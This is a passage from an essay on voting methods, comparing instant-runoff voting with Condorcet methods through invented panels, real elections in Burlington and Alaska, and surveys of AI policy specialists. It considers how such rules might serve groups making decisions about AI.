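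Nobody in the second panel ranks L last, so its preferences fit the line. Arranged along the line by first choice, the nine parties are T, T, T, T, L, L, O, O, O, and the median party, the fifth, favours L. The four parties that favour T and the two that favour L all prefer L to O, so L beats O by six to three. The three that favour O also prefer L to T, as do the two that favour L, so L beats T by five to four. The same argument works for any odd number of voters and any number of options on a line, because the median voter and everyone to one side always make up a majority, and they all prefer the median voter's favourite to any option on the other side.

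IRV nevertheless eliminates L first, because only two parties rank it first. One of those ballots goes to T and the other to O, and T wins by five to four. L would have beaten either of them, so this is a Condorcet failure caused by a centre squeeze. (It is not an upward monotonicity failure. L has only 22% of the first choices, below Miller's 25% threshold, so extra support cannot make T lose.)

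If views on AI did lie on one line, a Condorcet completion method would never need its procedure for cycles, which would be a good argument for using such a method.

Some decisions cannot be reduced to a single dimension. For example, three parties might divide a safety budget among three research priorities, with each party caring only about funding for its own priority.

| Budget | Party 1's priority | Party 2's priority | Party 3's priority | Budget that beats it |
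|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0% | B |
| B | 60% | 0% | 40% | C |
| C | 0% | 45% | 55% | A |

Parties 1 and 3 prefer B to A, parties 2 and 3 prefer C to B, and parties 1 and 2 prefer A to C, so the majority preferences form a cycle. A group like this never has a Condorcet winner if every possible division is allowed, because two parties can always gain by taking money from the third. Cycles would be less likely if the parties valued a balanced budget for its own sake, but dividing budgets, computing power or committee seats creates this problem to some degree.

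### How views on AI policy line up

Evidence is mixed on whether opinions about AI fall along a single line, and in particular on whether that line runs from the political left to the right.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed people in seven countries, found that neither political ideology nor trust in government shaped support for regulating AI. People who saw AI as a high risk, and those who knew more about it, were more supportive. When respondents chose between designs for regulation, an emphasis on safety changed the probability of choosing a design by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of who would regulate or at what level. Preferences were much the same for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

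A shared preference for safety could prevent cycles even if people's views don't fall along a single line, since people who agree on the most important feature of a policy will tend to rank policies similarly. But the effect of safety on people's preferences is an average, which could come from most people caring a little about safety or from some people caring a lot. It also doesn't show whether they would agree on which of three safety policies is best.

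Politicians may be more partisan on the subject than the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys in 2022 and 2023, found that party affiliation strongly correlated with AI policy preferences. Republican officials were less supportive of government regulation in general. If national governments divide the same way, their views on AI might fit the left–right line fairly well, which would give them the same protection against cycles that elections have.

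Other evidence suggests that views on AI vary along more than one dimension. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), many respondents were both hopeful and fearful about AI. Attitudes to regulation were closely tied to politics among those who saw AI mainly as a risk, while support among those who saw it as an opportunity depended more on whether they thought the policy was adequate. A single line from "for AI" to "against AI" would misplace many of these people. Extra dimensions make cycles possible but not necessarily common, since Barbaro and Kurella found almost none in elections that needed three dimensions to describe.

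AI experts seem to divide more neatly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found two clusters among them. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to believe that people overstate catastrophic risks, that AI systems will have no goals of their own, and that we can turn them off if they misbehave. Those in the second see AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent, expect it to have drives towards self-preservation, and prioritize safety research and caution.

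If the parties to a decision fell into these two camps, cycles would be unlikely, because the members of each camp would rank the proposals in roughly the same order. A centre squeeze like the one in the second invented panel would be a greater risk, especially if the camps were about equal in size, as in McCune and Wilson's simulations.

None of these four studies had people rank complete policies. A mixed panel came closest in a 2024 survey on AI governance in the European Union, which Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) report in *Governing rapid technological change*. They invited 203 specialists, but only 22 replied in the first round: five policymakers, eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, and two from industry. On one question, 21 of them ranked five priorities from 1 (most important) to 5.

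| Priority | Average rank | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, fairness and trustworthiness | 2.81 | 1.75 | 4 |
| Regulating computing power and data | 3.00 | 1.34 | 2 |
| Safety evaluations and limits on model development | 3.00 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Antitrust and open-source policies | 3.05 | 1.47 | 2 |
| Citizen participation | 3.14 | 1.49 | 3 |

Ojanen and colleagues added up the ranks, which amounts to the Borda rule. The average ranks are almost equal. If 21 people ranked five priorities at random, the priorities' average ranks would be at least this far apart about 97% of the time. So the panel as a whole had no detectable preference, which is when a small group is most likely to have ties and cycles.

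The individual rankings were not random, though. The interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the answers, is four for transparency. That is the largest possible, so at least six of the 21 people ranked transparency first and at least six ranked it last. For safety evaluations the range is zero, so at least 11 people ranked them exactly third. Given the average and the standard deviation, no more than three people can have ranked them first.

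Safety evaluations thus looked like a compromise option, with few enthusiasts and few opponents. Under IRV they would have been at serious risk of early elimination, while transparency would have started with at least twice as many first choices. We can't tell from the averages whether safety evaluations would have won any head-to-head comparisons, but the pattern that leads to a centre squeeze appears in a real group of AI policy specialists.

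The panel also found ranking difficult. Respondents said many of the options were equally important, and the second round asked for ratings instead. The form of the question affected the result. Respondents rated new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance, such as citizen panels, as highly desirable (4.14 out of 5 on average), but citizen participation came last when they had to rank it against other priorities. A ballot that forbids equal ranks would have recorded preferences that some respondents said they didn't have, while one that allows equal ranks would make ties more likely in a panel of this size.

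Another of the panel's rankings showed more agreement. Among seven emerging issues, the need to stop regulation from stifling innovation had an average rank of 5.1, clearly lower in the ranking than the midpoint of 4. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that this may reflect who was on the panel. Two of the 22 respondents were from industry, and another group could well have ranked the issue differently. In a large electorate, two more voters from industry would make no difference.

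### Misreporting in a small group

Voters in a large election rarely have the information or the numbers to exploit IRV's failures. In Pierce County, thousands of them would have had to switch together, but in the second invented panel, a single party that favours the pause can change the result by ranking licences first. T then has four first choices, L three and O two. O is eliminated, both of its ballots go to L, and L beats T by five to four. All three parties that favour the pause get their second choice instead of their last.

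If they know the other six parties' positions, they can work this out by hand. Here the manoeuvre elects the Condorcet winner, so it does no harm by Condorcet's standard. The four parties that want T might object that it rewards whoever is best informed.

A Condorcet completion method would elect L without anyone misreporting, but it creates a different incentive to misreport. The four parties that favour T could rank L last despite preferring it to O, a tactic known as burial. In the reported votes, L would then beat T by five to four, T would beat O by five to four, and O would beat L by seven to two. This is a cycle, although the honest rankings had a Condorcet winner. Minimax would treat T and O as tied, because each has lost only one contest and by a single vote. Instead of the certain election of their second choice, the four parties would have an even chance of getting their first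 or their last.

Parties that fear a pause much more than they dislike licences would not take that gamble. Electowiki notes that every Condorcet method is open to burial in some elections, but it also cites a result that limits how much this should count in IRV's favour. If a method always lets a coordinated majority force the outcome it wants, as IRV does, then changing it to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one never increases the proportion of elections in which strategic voting works.

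Burial also makes evidence about small groups harder to interpret. The panel's views fit on a line, but anyone looking at the reported rankings would conclude that they don't. Parties can also hide a real cycle by agreeing beforehand to support one proposal. A few strategic ballots seldom affect the majorities in an electorate of 70,000, but they can create or hide a cycle in the reported rankings of a panel of nine.

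Some evidence suggests that organisations present their views on AI differently to different audiences. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) argues that the advantages and drawbacks of expressing a position vary between public and private settings, and that being observed can change the incentive to misrepresent it. An organisation with established ties to policymakers can use working groups and expert committees, so it has less need to argue in public. A secret ballot might therefore produce different rankings from a public one, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

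Anthis and colleagues tested different negotiating styles in 5,947 budget discussions among AI agents. They varied the instructions that each simulated person gave their agent, then compared the budget that the person wanted with the one that the group adopted. Agents got closer to the desired budget when told to be less cooperative or to write longer messages. Stating demands in numbers also helped, even when the numbers were exaggerated, though honest numbers worked better.

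The last result is mildly encouraging, since being precise and truthful was the best of the three tactics. That might change if every agent exaggerated, or if the agents learned from experience what works. Instead of voting, these agents tried to persuade an AI system that drafted the budget, so the findings are about influence before a vote rather than misreporting in one. Agents that spoke later in the discussion also had more influence, so whoever sets the speaking order can give some agents an advantage.

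Setting the order of votes can be more powerful still. Suppose the chair of the first invented panel puts two proposals to a vote and then puts the winner against the third. Since L beats T, T beats O and O beats L, the proposal that the chair holds back until the end always wins if the other two are chosen accordingly:

| First vote | Second vote | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| L beats T | O beats L | O |
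| T beats O | L beats T | L |
| O beats L | T beats O | T |

Every party votes honestly each time, and the chair still decides the outcome. The chair can't do this in the second panel, because L wins in any order.

Under IRV, the choice of which options to list gives a similar opportunity even when views lie on a line. If the second panel's list contained only T and L, L would win by five to four. Adding O, the pause, takes first choices from L on its stricter side, and L is eliminated. The parties that favour T therefore have an interest in keeping the pause on the ballot, even though it is their last choice. A Condorcet completion method removes this particular incentive, because when there is a Condorcet winner, neither removing losing options nor adding an option that the winner beats can change the result.

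Debian's procedure limited agenda control. Developers could add proposals during a published discussion period, the ballot included the choice to adopt nothing, and a single count compared every pair of options. A group of governments and companies could copy all of this, but it would still have to agree on who may propose an option.

### How AI bodies collect views now

The usual ways of consulting people about AI, such as government calls for written comments, do not ask them to rank options. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined such calls in three countries and found that the mix of respondents varied considerably. In Australia, individuals made 36% of the submissions (161), firms 23.7% (106), and universities, think tanks and other research bodies 14.8% (66). The mix differed between countries partly because each government designed and publicised its consultation differently.

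A vote among the people who submitted comments would therefore reflect the invitation as much as public opinion. But officials do not hold a vote. They read the comments and decide how to use them, and they may give more weight to a detailed submission than to a short one. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in influencing AI policy through the media, lobbying and congressional testimony. In the public comments it studied, over half of commenters cited their own work. Civil society organisations cited each type of evidence at two to three times the rate of businesses. The paper concludes that a small set of organisations that repeatedly introduce their own sources, rather than industry as a whole, creates the risk of a few sources dominating the evidence.

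Some AI developers have asked the public to vote, but on separate statements. In Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathers public preferences about how language models should behave, participants could write statements and vote on other people's with options such as "agree" and "disagree", as *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) describes. Sorting statements by their level of agreement cannot produce a cycle, since each statement has a single percentage. It can produce a contradiction instead. Suppose three equally large groups vote on these invented statements about a chatbot:

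| Statement | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It should give personal medical advice | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| If it gives such advice, it should ask for the user's medical history | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| It should ask for the user's medical history | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |

The majority's answers contradict each other, even though each group's answers are consistent. A chatbot cannot follow all three majorities, so whoever turns the votes into a set of principles has to drop one. Asking voters to rank complete sets of principles would avoid the contradiction but make a cycle possible again.

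Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization negotiate a single text in committee, and their members then vote to approve or reject it. A vote between two choices cannot produce a cycle or a centre squeeze. Either could occur only earlier, while the committee is deciding which version to put forward, and no ballots would record it.

No published case seems to exist in which companies, governments and civil society groups ranked competing AI proposals to reach a joint decision. Debian's voters were individual developers, and Ojanen and colleagues ran a survey. So nobody can calculate a failure rate for these groups, as Graham-Squire and McCune did for American cities. When a committee settles on one draft without recording how its members ranked the alternatives, nobody can tell whether it dropped an option that most of them preferred.

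## What one failure costs, and what guarding against it costs

IRV missed the Condorcet winner in 1.1% of the contested American elections that Graham-Squire and McCune examined. A group that makes one decision a year might reasonably ignore a risk that small, but one that makes hundreds, or that cannot undo its mistakes, might not, especially if it could avoid them with little effort.

If decisions are independent and each has probability p of a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1.1%, that chance passes one half at 63 decisions. The table gives the results for other rates from the election record.

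| Source of the rate | Rate | Decisions needed to pass one half | Chance of a failure in 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV, contested elections, low end of the confidence interval | 0.1% | 693 | 10% |
| IRV, all American elections (2 of 536) | 0.37% | 186 | 31% |
| IRV, contested elections | 1.1% | 63 | 67% |
| IRV, contested elections, high end of the confidence interval | 4% | 17 | 98% |
| Borda, contested elections | 6.3% | 11 | 99.8% |

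Failures in decisions about AI are probably not independent, because the same parties often meet again and divide along the same lines. Suppose the 1.1% is an average over 30 groups, one of which splits three ways on everything and has a failure a third of the time, while the other 29 never have one. After each group has made 63 decisions, that one group would have had about 21 failures. The average per group is about 0.7, the same as with independent decisions, but the same people in that one group could be losing each time.

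The 1.1% is also doubtful, because it comes from IRV elections that parties had mostly narrowed to two serious candidates, while standard AI training is closer to the Borda rule. A committee that keeps negotiating until every member is willing to sign might have almost no failures. The figure of 63 therefore illustrates how quickly a small risk adds up, but it is not a forecast for any AI body.

The harm from a single failure varies even more than the failure rate. Alaska's failure affected who held a House seat for a few months, and voters chose again that November. Begich, whom IRV had eliminated, won the seat in 2024. *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026) reports that he kept it in November 2026, by 51.35% to 48.65% in the final round. A company can likewise revise a chatbot's policy, but it cannot take back a model once people have downloaded the weights.

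If failures occur 1.1% of the time, a safeguard that always works is worth using when a failure would be more than about 91 times as bad as the burden of using it once. The threshold is 25 times at a 4% failure rate and 1,000 times at 0.1%. A safeguard that takes almost no effort therefore makes sense for most decisions, and a burdensome one only for serious decisions.

### After the failures in Burlington and Alaska

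Burlington's voters repealed IRV in March 2010, a year after it elected Kiss over Montroll. The vote was 3,972 to 3,669, according to Ballotpedia's *Burlington, Vermont, Question 5, Repeal of Ranked-Choice Voting Measure (March 2010)*. It is unclear how much the Condorcet failure contributed. The news site VTDigger writes that voters had soured on Kiss, who won re-election without leading in first choices. In *Burlington voters overwhelmingly back amendment to restore ranked choice voting*, FairVote blames a scandal involving the mayor and adds that turnout was barely half that of the city's 2021 vote on IRV.

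The repeal restored the city's earlier rule, under which a candidate could win with 40% of the vote, and the top two went to a separate runoff if nobody reached that share. Wright led in 2009 with only about a third of first choices, so he would have faced Kiss, who beat him head to head on the IRV ballots. The old rule would therefore probably not have elected Wright, and restoring it was no remedy for anyone who thought Montroll should have won.

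In 2021, more than 60% of Burlington voters chose to bring IRV back, according to the newspaper Seven Days. Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, wrote that the 2009 election had "yielded flawed results" but that political opinion had since changed. IRV returned first for the city council and then, in 2023, for the mayor. The city charter, as published by the Vermont General Assembly in *The Vermont Statutes Online*, has no provision for a Condorcet winner who is eliminated early, so the 2009 ballots would elect Kiss again.

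Alaskans kept IRV in 2024 by 160,973 votes to 160,230, so 372 people changing sides would have repealed it. Its supporters had raised $14 million for the campaign, according to The Washington Times (2024). In November 2026 Alaskans kept it again, by 54% to 46%, which Huang calls the largest margin in the state's three votes on the system. Both repeal measures also covered Alaska's open primary, so neither vote was on IRV alone.

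By 2026 the main controversy was over who was on the ballot. Percival describes a Senate race in which a retired teacher named Daniel J. Sullivan ran against Senator Dan S. Sullivan. The *New York Times* reported that operatives aligned with Peltola had helped recruit candidates to weaken the senator, but Peltola denied any involvement. She won with 50.14% of first choices. The senator accepted the certified result while state and federal investigations continued, according to Alaska Beacon's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026).

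None of Alaska's three main statewide races in 2026 is likely to have been a Condorcet failure. Peltola and the new governor, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, each had a majority of first choices. Begich had 47.5% of first choices in the House race and beat the runner-up in the final round. To beat Begich head to head, a minor candidate would have needed the support of more than 90% of the voters who did not rank Begich first.

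Two cases are too few to show how the public reacts to a Condorcet failure, and neither place offered voters a Condorcet method as the alternative. But in both places, people who disliked the rule had an established way to challenge it, and Burlington's voters changed it twice. A panel of companies and governments may have no such procedure. Members who think they lost unfairly under its voting rule might then only be able to complain or leave.

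### Three ways to resolve a cycle

A group can avoid Condorcet failures by using a Condorcet completion method, but it has to choose one. Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, give an example in which 35% of voters rank X over Y over Z, 34% rank Y over Z over X, and 31% rank Z over X over Y. Y beats Z by 69% to 31%, X beats Y by 66% to 34%, and Z beats X by 65% to 35%. The three best-known completion methods resolve this cycle as follows:

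- **Minimax** compares worst defeats. X's is by 30 points, Y's by 32 and Z's by 38, so X wins.
- **Ranked pairs** takes the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. It accepts Y over Z, then X over Y. These put X above Z, so it rejects the majority for Z over X, and X wins.
- **Schulze** compares chains of majorities, and a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The chain from X through Y to Z has a strength of 66%, while Z's direct majority over X is 65%. X's direct majority over Y is 66%, while the chain from Y through Z to X has a strength of 65%. X has the stronger chain both times and wins.

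All three methods in effect overrule the smallest majority. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) shows that the methods are always the same rule when there are three options. Condorcet proposed that rule in 1785. Some other completion methods give different results. Black's method, which elects the Borda winner when there is a cycle, would choose Y in this example.

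The three methods can disagree when there are four or more options, but leaving aside two ties, they agreed in all 16 recorded elections without a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić's BallotRank matched them in only six of the 16. One disagreement was in the Scottish ward of West Garioch, where Grant, Payne and Smith formed a cycle. The three older methods choose Payne, while BallotRank chooses Smith or Grant, depending on a technical setting. The ward had three seats, and all three candidates won one.

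In both American elections with a cycle, the three older methods pick the same winner as IRV, according to Todd and Volić. If Burlington and Alaska are the only Condorcet failures among their 538 American elections, switching from IRV to any of these methods would have changed two results.

### Moulin's theorem

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four options and 25 voters, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one has a no-show paradox for some set of ballots. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, used a computer search to lower the required number of voters from 25 to 12.

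Here is an invented example with 14 voters. The last two may vote or stay home.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B | D | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B | D |
| 3 | D | C | A | B |
| 2 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 (may stay home) | A | B | C | D |

The next table shows each option's worst defeat and the minimax winner:

| Option | If the two stay home | If the two vote |
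|---|---|---|
| A | Loses to C, 10–2 | Loses to C, 10–4 |
| B | Loses to A, 8–4 | Loses to A, 10–4 |
| C | Loses to D, 9–3 | Loses to D, 9–5 |
| D | Loses to B, 9–3 | Loses to B, 11–3 |
| Winner | B | C |

The two voters get their second choice if they stay home. Voting widens A's margin over B and narrows D's margin over C, which gives them their third choice instead. Ranked pairs and Schulze produce the same two winners.

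The theorem proves that such profiles exist, not that they are common. The paradox needs a cycle or a tie, either before or after the extra voters are added. Suppose B is the Condorcet winner before they are added. If they prefer B to C, their votes only increase B's majority over C, so C cannot become the Condorcet winner. This paradox should therefore be rare under a Condorcet method where cycles are rare.

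With three options, minimax never produces the no-show paradox if the group fixes an order for breaking ties. With four options, it can produce the paradox with only seven voters, however the group breaks ties. Brandt, Geist and Peters found a Condorcet method that avoids the paradox with four options and up to 11 voters, and agrees with minimax in 99.8% of cases. But a computer constructed that method case by case, so it would be hard to explain to the losing side.

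Condorcet methods have another defect, even with three options. Brandt, Dong and Peters show that with eight or more voters, any such method can pick the same winner in two separate groups but a different winner from their combined ballots. For example, policy X could win in each of two national panels, but policy Y could win when their ballots are pooled. This can also happen under IRV.

IRV also has problems with turnout. McCune and Wilson (2024), in *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections*, studied cases in which extra voters who rank a losing candidate last make that candidate win. In a 2023 Minneapolis council race, with three candidates left, Jenkins had 3,591 votes, Stevenson 3,640 and White 668. After White was eliminated, Jenkins beat Stevenson by 3,894 to 3,856. If 3,000 more people had ranked White first, Jenkins second and Stevenson last,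 Jenkins would have been third and eliminated, and Stevenson would have beaten White by 5,070 to 4,680.

McCune and Wilson find that this happens much more often than IRV's other paradoxes, though the numbers can be unrealistic. This example works only with 2,924 to 3,389 extra voters, in a race where about 7,900 people ranked any of the three candidates.

### Condorcet methods against IRV

Foley, a law professor, and Maskin, a Nobel laureate in economics, want American states to try Condorcet voting. They argue that if most voters prefer one candidate to each of the others, electing anyone else defies the majority. They also argue that the candidate most voters prefer in this way is usually a compromise between the extremes.

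Foley and Maskin also argue that counting failures in past elections understates the harm from IRV, because centrists who expect to lose do not run. Their example is the 2022 Senate race in Ohio, where the Republican senator Rob Portman retired. They estimate that as an independent he would have had 16% of first choices, against 46% for the Republican JD Vance and 38% for the Democrat Tim Ryan. IRV would have eliminated him in the first round, but head to head he would have beaten Vance by 54% to 46% and Ryan by 60% to 40%. These figures are an educated guess, and nobody knows how many such candidates there are. But an AI panel could also lose compromise proposals that people never submit because they expect IRV to eliminate them, and a failure rate would not include those cases.

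IRV is easy to describe as a series of rounds, and the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy prefers it partly for practical reasons. A Condorcet method needs a second procedure that most voters will never see used. But its pairwise results are easy to read, and officials can add up tables from different places, whereas IRV needs all the ballots to determine who is eliminated in each round.

IRV also has a property called later-no-harm: ranking a second choice can never hurt a voter's first choice, because the count doesn't reach the second choice until the first is eliminated. Under a Condorcet method, a second choice counts immediately against every option ranked lower, which can make it the Condorcet winner instead of the voter's favourite. Voters who realise this may rank only one option. If many did, a Condorcet method would lose much of its advantage, as McCune and colleagues found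 when they shortened the ballots in their simulations.

For the same reason, voters cannot gain under IRV by burying a rival. Foley and Maskin use the Alaska special election to show how burial could work under a Condorcet method. Suppose Peltola supporters making up 12% of the electorate had ranked Palin above Begich, their actual second choice. Palin would have beaten Begich, creating a cycle, and Black's method would have elected Peltola.

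But Foley and Maskin use rounded percentages, and their result depends on the rounding. On the full ballots, the same manoeuvre elects Palin, the last choice of the voters who tried it. If minimax measures defeats by margin, Begich still wins when up to 21,420 voters bury him, and Palin wins when more do. If it instead measures defeats by the number of votes for the opponent, burial can elect Peltola, but it takes at least 24,268 of the 47,419 voters who ranked her first and Begich second. Under IRV, 2,583 of Palin's supporters would have been enough to elect Begich by ranking him first. In this election, a Condorcet method would have been harder to exploit than IRV.

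Foley and Maskin propose a completion method designed to make burial fail. When there is a cycle, it eliminates the candidate who is first in the fewest different rankings, ignoring any ranking that fewer than 4% of voters submitted. Centrists tend to survive because their supporters divide over whom to rank second. The 4% cutoff comes from elections in Maine and Alaska and would exclude no rankings on a panel of nine, where each voter is 11% of the electorate.

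Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023) defend IRV on more philosophical grounds in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*. They argue that it follows a different idea of majority rule, in which people who back one major candidate need not have a say between two others. In Alaska, this would leave Palin's supporters out of the choice between Begich and Peltola, and Peltola would win by 75,799 to 53,810. They compare this with a party primary, where only members vote.

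This argument's weakness is that IRV's own order of elimination determines who counts as a major candidate. Hyman and colleagues prove that IRV is the only method that meets their criterion, so the criterion largely restates IRV's rule. The comparison with a primary also fits poorly when a decision binds everyone. If a panel is choosing a safety standard, members who favour the strictest of three options still have a stake in which of the other two the panel adopts.

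The strongest practical objection to Condorcet methods may be that their winners can look weak to voters. McCune and Wilson point out that with three candidates, IRV and a Condorcet method disagree only when the Condorcet winner has the fewest first choices. So whenever switching from IRV to a Condorcet method changes the result of a three-way race, it elects the candidate who was third in first choices. Burlington's voters turned against IRV after it elected the candidate in second place, and might have been no happier with the one in third. Foley and Maskin acknowledge that nobody knows whether voters would embrace Condorcet voting if they understood it.

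### Full rankings, a pairwise table and an agreed fallback

A group can get much of the protection without settling this debate. It can collect complete rankings, publish the result of every head-to-head comparison, and agree in advance what to do if there is a cycle.

Public elections rarely produce complete rankings. Huang reports that in Alaska's 2026 race for governor, over two-thirds of the people whose first choice was a Republican also ranked a second candidate, after Republican leaders urged them to. Only 25% of those who ranked Kreiss-Tomkins first did so. He was the only Democrat and a front-runner, so his supporters had little reason to rank anyone else. A panel can require its members to rank every option, with ties allowed. In AI training, an annotator who ranks four responses gives the developer six comparisons. The developer should store each annotator's comparisons individually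 instead of keeping only the majority's choice.

The pairwise table is small, with one comparison for each pair of options, or m(m − 1)/2 comparisons for m options. Three options need three comparisons, and nine need 36. Anyone can check the table for a Condorcet winner or a cycle and see how close each contest was.

Publishing the ballots as well lets outsiders check the count. Alaska posted its anonymised ballot record on election night in 2026 and kept updating it. FairVote's IRV counts were nearly identical to the official ones. But in a small panel, a list of complete rankings could reveal how each member voted, so publishing only the table may be safer.

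The group needs to choose its fallback before it votes, because afterwards everyone will know who would win under each one. In Foley and Maskin's cycle, X's supporters would argue for minimax and Y's for Black's method. The group could also agree to keep the existing policy, use a lottery, or send the proposals back for redrafting. If it chooses minimax, it should specify how to measure a defeat, since the choice of measure decided the winner in Minneapolis.

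A group that already uses IRV could elect the Condorcet winner if the table shows one and the IRV winner otherwise. This is a Condorcet completion method, so Moulin's theorem applies. But it would have elected Montroll in Burlington and Begich in Alaska, and left the results in Minneapolis and Oakland unchanged. Publishing the table while keeping plain IRV puts the group's legitimacy at greater risk, because after a Condorcet failure the losing side would have official proof that most voters preferred its option to the winner.
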